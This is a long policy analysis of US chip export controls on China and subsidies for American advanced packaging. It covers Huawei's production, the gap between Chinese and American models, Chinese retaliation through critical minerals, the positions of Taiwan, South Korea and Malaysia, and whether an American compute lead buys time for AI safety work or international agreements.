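Packaging is the strongest part of China's chip industry. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and American controls on packaging equipment are looser than those on other chipmaking equipment. Epoch AI finds that the controls cover some of the machines that etch holes for the vertical connections in a stack, and machines that fill those holes with copper, but not most of the machines that align, bond, cut and inspect dies. Besi, a Dutch company that makes bonding machines, earned 45 percent of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year.

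Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only 20 percent, so the remaining 3.3-fold improvement has to come mainly from putting more silicon in each package. Without design improvements, Huawei would need about 2,700 square millimetres of processor dies, or nearly seven dies the size of those in the 950. The package would also need more memory, and one bad connection could ruin the whole package.

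Huawei also plans to stack processor dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. The first Ascend to use it is due in 2030, while Nvidia reportedly plans to stack much denser dies in 2028.

Outside the chip package, Huawei connects more chips in each system than Nvidia does. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's Blackwell rack links 72 accelerators. By commonly reported figures, the Huawei system draws about 560 kilowatts and the Nvidia rack about 145. The Huawei system is about 1.7 times as fast at 16-bit precision, so it uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation.

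China can afford the extra electricity that Huawei's chips need. The Huawei system uses about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run one chip continuously for four years would cost about $4,000. Electricity for the same computing power from an Nvidia rack would cost less than half as much. By comparison, Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* expects China to accept higher power use in return for control over its chip supply.

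Communication between chips may be a harder problem than power. Huawei's next system connects 8,192 chips, but it cannot give every pair a full-speed link. Traffic between distant chips has to share connections that may be congested, so programmers need to keep most traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well this works. Building larger systems also does not increase the supply of chips.

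### Whether controls speed up self-reliance

Jensen Huang and other critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. If they are right, Chinese buyers should switch to domestic chips, investment should rise, and Chinese output should gain on American output. Supporters of the controls also expect buyers to switch, because the controls leave buyers little choice, so purchasing data alone cannot show which side is right. But supporters predict that shortages of tools and memory will hold back Chinese output, so that China falls further behind.

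Chinese buyers have shifted toward domestic chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese accelerator market fell from 66 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2025, and the investment bank Bernstein expected it to fall to 8 percent in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The article also cites a Chinese count that put Nvidia's share at 55 percent in 2025. TrendForce forecasts that Chinese suppliers will take almost 90 percent of the market in 2026, but UBS doesn't expect that until 2028, according to Hindustan Times. In June, Chinese technology executives told Bloomberg Intelligence that they spent 30 percent of their accelerator budgets on local chips and planned to spend 46 percent over the next year (The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*).

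But domestic companies can gain market share even if total sales fall. About 4 million accelerators were sold in 2025, according to the Chinese count, including 1.64 million from domestic companies. If domestic shipments rose by 83 percent in 2026, as TrendForce forecasts for high-end chips, they would reach 3 million. If that were 90 percent of the market, total sales would be only 3.3 million, a sixth less than in 2025. The sources define the market differently, so this calculation only illustrates how China could become more self-reliant and still have fewer new chips.

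The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) cites a Chinese research team's forecast that China will spend $220 billion on AI this year, about a quarter of the American total. Beijing also plans to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, with local suppliers providing at least 80 percent of the technology. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns against assuming that such ambitions have been achieved. Although China spends about a quarter as much as the US, Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia, so access to tools and memory seems to limit production more than money does.

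Huawei's chip output is growing quickly in absolute terms. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations had treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption for 2025, twice the highest public estimate. Even assuming that many, followed by 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, it calculated that Huawei's computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. American analysts underestimated how many chips Huawei could make, but so far they have been right that it is not catching up with Nvidia.

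Huawei's long-term outlook is better. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

None of these figures show what would have happened without controls. Beijing wanted domestic chips for its own reasons, and it turned away H200s even after Washington approved their sale. The controls also work in opposite directions. Limits on finished chips send customers to Huawei, and those customers help improve its software. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers present, but it plans to train V5 mainly on Ascend 950s in 2027, Singh reports. Controls on lithography and HBM limit how many customers Huawei can supply.

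On balance, the controls have probably increased Chinese demand for domestic chips and slowed Chinese production of them. This makes the equipment and HBM controls more valuable than the argument about chip sales suggests. If Washington relaxed those controls while still restricting accelerators, Huawei would have both the customers and the means to supply them. Washington should also extend the equipment controls to the bonding machines Huawei needs for stacked processors, provided the Dutch and Austrian governments agree to do the same, because an American rule would be harder to enforce if the main suppliers' governments opposed it.

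### What Chinese developers say and build

Several Chinese companies say they are short of compute. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage could get worse over the next two years, Hindustan Times reports. Moonshot, the startup behind the Kimi models, paused new subscriptions when it neared its server limit, according to Creative Strategies. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Moonshot's pause is more convincing evidence than a statement, because turning away paying customers loses revenue, while executives may blame shortages for delays that have other causes.

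Chinese models are still fairly close to American ones. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. On Artificial Analysis's index in late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, but notes that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which slightly disadvantaged Chinese models.

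Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, put the American lead at only 2.7 percent in March, according to The News International's *US China AI gap hits near zero, Stanford report shows*. A small difference in scores can still represent months of work, and one release can change it. Developers' claims also need checking. Moonshot said its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, but a joint American and British government assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations.

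Some of these models may have depended on American chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. His evidence, which ChinaTalk describes as fingerprints in six models, is indirect and cannot show whether a laboratory used smuggled chips or rented them abroad. The White House has separately said that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If that is right, K3 is little evidence of what a Chinese laboratory could do without Blackwells, because Moonshot got around the controls to train it.

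Chinese laboratories also do more with each chip. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed their focus on efficiency partly to their limited compute. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that publishing models openly also helps, because wide use leads to faster improvement. But Epoch AI points out that an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps laboratories with little compute more than those with a lot.

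Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, helps developers that are behind. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. IFP estimates that distillation closes about half the gap between Chinese and American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 or 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they could not follow American ones. That estimate also includes other benefits of following, such as copying methods that American laboratories have already shown to work.

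### Why a narrow gap does not show that controls failed

A very large difference in compute produces a fairly small difference in time. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that China's compute disadvantage alone would put it about 13 months behind. A sixteenfold disadvantage is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for about 3.3 months. Distillation helps Chinese laboratories about as much as having four times as many chips, or two doublings. That halves the gap to about 6.5 months, which matches the benchmark results.

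By the same arithmetic, a control that halved China's compute would widen the gap between models by only about three months. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of the Chinese compute suitable for frontier training. Losing all of them would widen the gap by about two months. The effect on compute itself would last longer, because China would need time to replace the chips. ChinaTalk calculates that each tenth of rented capacity the November rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028.

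Benchmark scores also don't measure how many people can use a model. Heim compares chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products or supply a large market. Similarly, a Chinese laboratory can match last spring's American models by concentrating its chips on one training run, but have too few left for experiments and customers. Controls that aim to limit China's use of AI across its economy and armed forces could therefore succeed even if its best model were only weeks behind.

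The controls would be failing if China's share of the world's compute rose for several years, or if renting an advanced chip in China cost no more than elsewhere. Another sign of failure would be a Chinese lab training a frontier model on chips with Chinese dies and Chinese HBM, and serving it widely without limiting new customers. H200 server prices in China tripled in the year to November 2026, which points to a shortage.

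The coming year should provide a better test, because the November rule threatens a source of compute that Chinese laboratories were using for frontier training. If Chinese models stay six or seven months behind through 2027 even though rented capacity has shrunk, compute matters less to the gap than supporters of the controls believe. If the gap widens, the cause would be harder to identify, because American laboratories are also making distillation harder. Analysts could separate the two causes by comparing companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while the startups DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu have much smaller ones. Limits on distillation should hurt both groups, so if the startups fall further behind the three large companies, the loss of rented chips is the likelier cause.

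BIS could make this test much more reliable by publishing an annual total of the capacity that foreign data centres provide to Chinese customers. Exporters now have to find out this information, and the total would replace the weakest estimate in the count of China's compute with a measured figure.

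## Judging the two tools together

Washington uses export controls to limit China's computing power, and it subsidizes chip packaging to make its own supply more secure. The two policies affect each other because they rely on the same factories and allies. China can also retaliate against a new control years before a new American packaging plant begins production.

### Days for a rule, years for a plant

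BIS released the remote-access rule on Monday, 16 November 2026. By Thursday, when it took effect, TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers that they were suspending some deliveries while they applied for licences, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. Amkor's Arizona grant is taking much longer to affect supply. Amkor agreed preliminary terms in July 2024 and will probably start production about four years later, in the second half of 2028.

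Acting so fast has drawbacks. The pause affected phone processors as well as AI chips, and The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a report that TSMC also held shipments to designers outside China. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. But officials can correct or withdraw a rule as quickly as they issued it, as they did with the H20 requirement, whereas Amkor's plant should outlast several administrations.

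Until late 2028 at the earliest, each new control risks Chinese retaliation against a supply chain that the subsidies have barely changed. Delaying controls until the plants open would be a mistake, because Chinese companies use any delay to stockpile, as they did with HBM in 2024. Holding larger reserves of memory and materials in the meantime would be better.

The two tools help each other in some ways. The HBM controls left more memory for American designers. The foundry rules depend on packagers that BIS trusts, and BIS can inspect a packager in Arizona without asking a foreign government.

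### Three cases for 2029

The Arizona packaging plants should have their first full year in 2029. If the combined fleet of the five leading American developers doubled every year from 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it would reach 49 million by the end of 2028. Doubling again in 2029 would require another 49 million, or about 5.8 million Rubin-sized chips. The earlier estimate for Arizona was 0.5 to 2.5 million such chips a year, equal to 4 to 21 million H100s. The table is calculated as if the five developers get all of Arizona's chips.

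| Case | Fleet at the end of 2029 | Without US packaging | Main needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal trade | 98 million | About 98 million | HBM, substrates, most processor dies |
| No supply from Taiwan for a year | 53 to 70 million | 49 million | HBM, substrates, spare parts |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | About 98 million | About 98 million | The materials, or parts containing them |

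The packaging subsidy is mostly insurance against a disruption to trade. While trade is normal, American packaging adds little compute, because TSMC would probably have put the same machines in Taiwan, and extra packaging lines anywhere will stand idle if memory is scarce.

The insurance would help if a blockade, war or earthquake stopped supply from Taiwan. Even then, the developers' fleet would grow by 9 to 43 percent instead of doubling. Reaching the higher figure would require TSMC's Arizona factories to supply about 17,000 wafers a month made on the 3-nanometre process, and GlobalFoundries to deliver interposers on schedule. South Korea would still have to ship most of the HBM. Other customers, including the armed forces, would compete for the same chips. If TSMC's own packaging plant opened late, Amkor might be able to do only the second stage of CoWoS, and the number of finished Nvidia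 accelerators could be close to zero.

An interruption in 2027 would be much worse, because neither Arizona plant will be open. TSMC's Arizona factories would have nowhere to send their Blackwell dies. Amkor's existing CoWoS-S lines could package about 2 million H200s a year, but they would need interposers from outside Taiwan.

Chips already in data centres would keep running. The five developers used about 38 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they outbid other users and raised their share to 50 percent, their computing power would grow by 31 percent without any new chips. For the first year, that might help them as much as the Arizona plants. The plants would be more valuable in a longer interruption, because the developers can take the same compute from other users only once.

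### A cut-off of materials

China has already tried the third case. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to new chip controls, then suspended the ban in November 2025. OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled during 2025, so a ban lasting most of the year did not visibly hold back its compute.

The materials' uses help explain this. Gallium goes into power electronics and radio chips, and germanium into infrared optics and optical fibre, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. Processors and HBM consist mainly of silicon. The ban also applied only to exports to the United States, so factories in Taiwan and South Korea could keep buying from China.

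American packaging does not help in this case and could increase the exposure, because a plant in Arizona is subject to a ban that does not apply to one in Taiwan. GlobalFoundries' subsidised work on silicon-germanium and optical chips is more exposed than ordinary packaging. China produces 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), and new refineries elsewhere will take years. But the United States uses only a few tens of tonnes of gallium metal a year, so the government could buy a two-year reserve for a tiny fraction of the cost of a packaging plant.

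Rare earths are a greater danger. Manufacturers use them in the magnets of precision motors, including the motors in chipmaking tools. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China replied the next month with sweeping rare-earth controls, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts. The two governments then shelved both measures. If China refused magnets to toolmakers in Japan and the Netherlands as well as to American companies, it could delay new packaging plants in every country.

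### How China answered the November rule

The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing. The rule strained that bargain. On 17 November China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)).

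A week later, the commerce ministry extended its suspension of the minerals ban rather than retaliate. The new suspension lasts only until 27 January 2027, whereas the previous one lasted a year. The shorter term lets Beijing reconsider soon after the wider trade truce expires on 10 January. Exporters still need licences, and the ban on sales to American military users never lapsed, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA for *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

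On 30 November China announced export controls on advanced humanoid robots. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) presents them as a response to American restrictions on foreign robots, so the controls are weak evidence that China was retaliating for the chip rule.

Beijing may respond more strongly to controls on chipmaking equipment. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict sales of such equipment to China, was likely to be "a pretty big red line". Equipment controls constrain Chinese chip production the most, so Washington should expect its most useful measures to carry the highest risk of a rare-earth cut-off.

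### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the Chinese account of the meeting gave no details or timetable and did not mention chip controls, rare earths or the truce. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the account did include a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. CNA noted soon afterwards that the White House had not yet released its own account.

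The meeting therefore left the rule in place and postponed the argument. Negotiators expect to discuss the truce at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Trump told Fox News that he might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better chips had replaced them, though the ban now before Congress could prevent that.

### What Taiwan, South Korea and Malaysia want

Taiwan wants to build enough in the United States to satisfy Washington without becoming replaceable. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has called for 40 percent of leading-edge chipmaking to move to the United States, arguing that it is illogical to have all of it 80 miles from China. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called such a shift "impossible" in an interview cited in Newsmax's *Taiwan* (2026). She expects Taiwan's capacity, including advanced packaging, to stay far larger than anything its companies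 build abroad. The government also intends to keep TSMC's most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

In November, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung described Taiwan as an "indispensable" partner in American AI (China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026)). Taiwanese companies are less able to refuse to expand abroad. Tien Wu, the chief operating officer of the packager ASE, said of such expansion, "I don't think we have a choice", in The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026). American officials can expect Taiwanese help with plants that would replace part of a year's lost production, but not with plants that would let the United States do without Taiwan.

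South Korea faces conflicting American demands. SK hynix is considering a $45 billion investment in New York, according to *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026). It reportedly hopes to pay for the plant partly with earnings from its factory in Dalian, China, but the Commerce Department has held up permits for the American tools that Dalian needs to expand (Korea JoongAng Daily, *U.S. push to tighten chip restrictions on China*). Dalian makes flash memory rather than HBM. If Washington values the New York plant more than it fears extra Chinese flash production, it could approve the tools on condition that SK hynix commits to New York.

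American trade officials have also cited a planned chip complex in Gwangju, where Samsung and SK hynix intend to build, as an example of Korean policy adding to excess capacity (Nam (2026), in *Chipmakers set to sign agreements for Gwangju facilities amid US tariff pressure*). Yet memory is the hardest input for American AI companies to get. *Trump's 300% tariff threat piles pressure on Samsung, SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reported on 6 December that Trump had renewed a threat of tariffs of up to 300 percent on companies that do not build in the United States. Such a tariff would raise the price of HBM long before any American plant could replace the imports.

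Malaysia depends more on renting out chips than on making them. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and people in the industry estimate that about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market (The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*). The government says it will comply with the American rule. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, calculates that even a six-month disruption and a delay to a quarter of construction would reduce growth in 2027 by only 0.19 percentage points (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). American cloud companies may replace some of the lost Chinese business.

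Compliance will still be difficult because Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose who uses them. Nvidia makes its cloud partners limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services, but at a site with more than about 1,550 H200s, an operator could respect that limit and still exceed the 12 million TPP threshold in BIS's new rule. BIS will need Malaysian officials to collect the customer information, so it should offer Malaysia faster licensing in return.

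### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made the best-known safety argument for export controls. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he warned that developers could build extremely powerful models before interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can explain how they work. He thinks well-enforced chip controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that democracies could use part of that lead for this research without letting China overtake them.

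The existing lead is much shorter, at about six or seven months. The advantage in training compute is roughly 16 to 1 today. By the estimates in the previous section, it would need to be about 50 to 1 for a one-year lead and more than 600 to 1 for a two-year lead if distillation continues. This arithmetic is crude, but it suggests that chip controls alone will not give Amodei the time he wants.

Someone also has to decide to use the lead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model of teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1, and more caution means slower progress. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses:

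Caution = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

The lead is the leader's advantage over its nearest rival, measured against the speed a team would gain by dropping all caution. Enmity is 0 if a team does not mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, caution is 0.6. If export controls raised the lead to 0.4 but the enmity to 0.8, caution would fall to 0.5. Each side of the dispute can therefore be right about one effect of the controls, and the result depends on which effect is larger.

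The model also shows a problem with applying Amodei's argument to American developers. The nearest rival of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic is one of the other two, and export controls don't widen the gap between them. A developer that paused for six months would be overtaken by an American competitor long before a Chinese one caught up.

### Whether controls help or prevent agreements

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms. Inspectors can find and count them, governments can withhold them, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how an agreement could use these properties. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would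 declare how it had trained the model, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check whether the results matched the saved records. Supply-chain records would show whether any chips were missing from the inspection.

The last step is the hardest. Inspectors might miss as much compute as the estimated 900,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, that many chips could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, more than 100 times the usual estimate for training GPT-4. The chips are scattered among many owners, so no one could easily combine them all, but an agreement would have to account for most of them. Because TSMC dominates packaging, its records could supply a nearly complete count of new chips. American packaging plants would not prevent such a count, since inspectors could visit them too.

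Opponents reply that controls push China to build a separate supply chain whose chips outsiders cannot count. Chinese-made chips already provide about two-fifths of China's compute. Beijing would also be reluctant to admit inspectors from a government trying to hold back the factories they would visit. Equipment controls partly address this objection by keeping the number of advanced Chinese factories small, which would leave fewer sites to inspect if Beijing ever agreed.

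Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that there is little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He warns that governments that act as if there were such a race may start one and lose the chance to cooperate. The rise in SMIC's shares after the November rule, by as much as 9 percent on hopes of more demand for domestic chips, fits part of his argument.

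The diplomatic record is less clear. In September 2026, while strict chip controls were in force, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a new dialogue would also compare ways to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

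Controls have not prevented talks, though neither government has accepted a limit on its own developers. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely since the Nvidia scandal because Chinese officials no longer know whom to talk to in a divided US administration. If she is right, a consistent American position would help the talks more than looser controls would.

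### Why more American compute is not a safety gain in itself

Export controls and packaging subsidies affect how many chips American developers can get. Neither policy requires developers to test a model, delay its release or spend any of the extra compute on safety research. A developer with more chips can run more safety experiments, and a developer short of chips may cut that work first. But extra chips also let a developer train a more powerful model sooner, and competition gives it a strong reason to do so.

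Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea of a safe American lead. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whichever country built it, and they call for an international treaty that would also restrict American chips. Amodei would reply that a country cannot safely stop while a rival continues. That is a good argument against stopping alone, but it doesn't explain why the leading developers should face no binding limits while they are ahead. Trump gave one reason in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. If officials treat every safeguard as a threat to the lead, they can never give up any of it for safety.

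BIS now requires exporters to find out who uses large clusters in Malaysia, but the government does not require the same information about larger clusters in Virginia or Texas. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, and to share safety test results for the largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress should restore these reporting requirements and keep the reports confidential, because Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. The government would then know how much compute American developers had and how they used it, and could offer China mutual inspections instead of demanding them only from Beijing.
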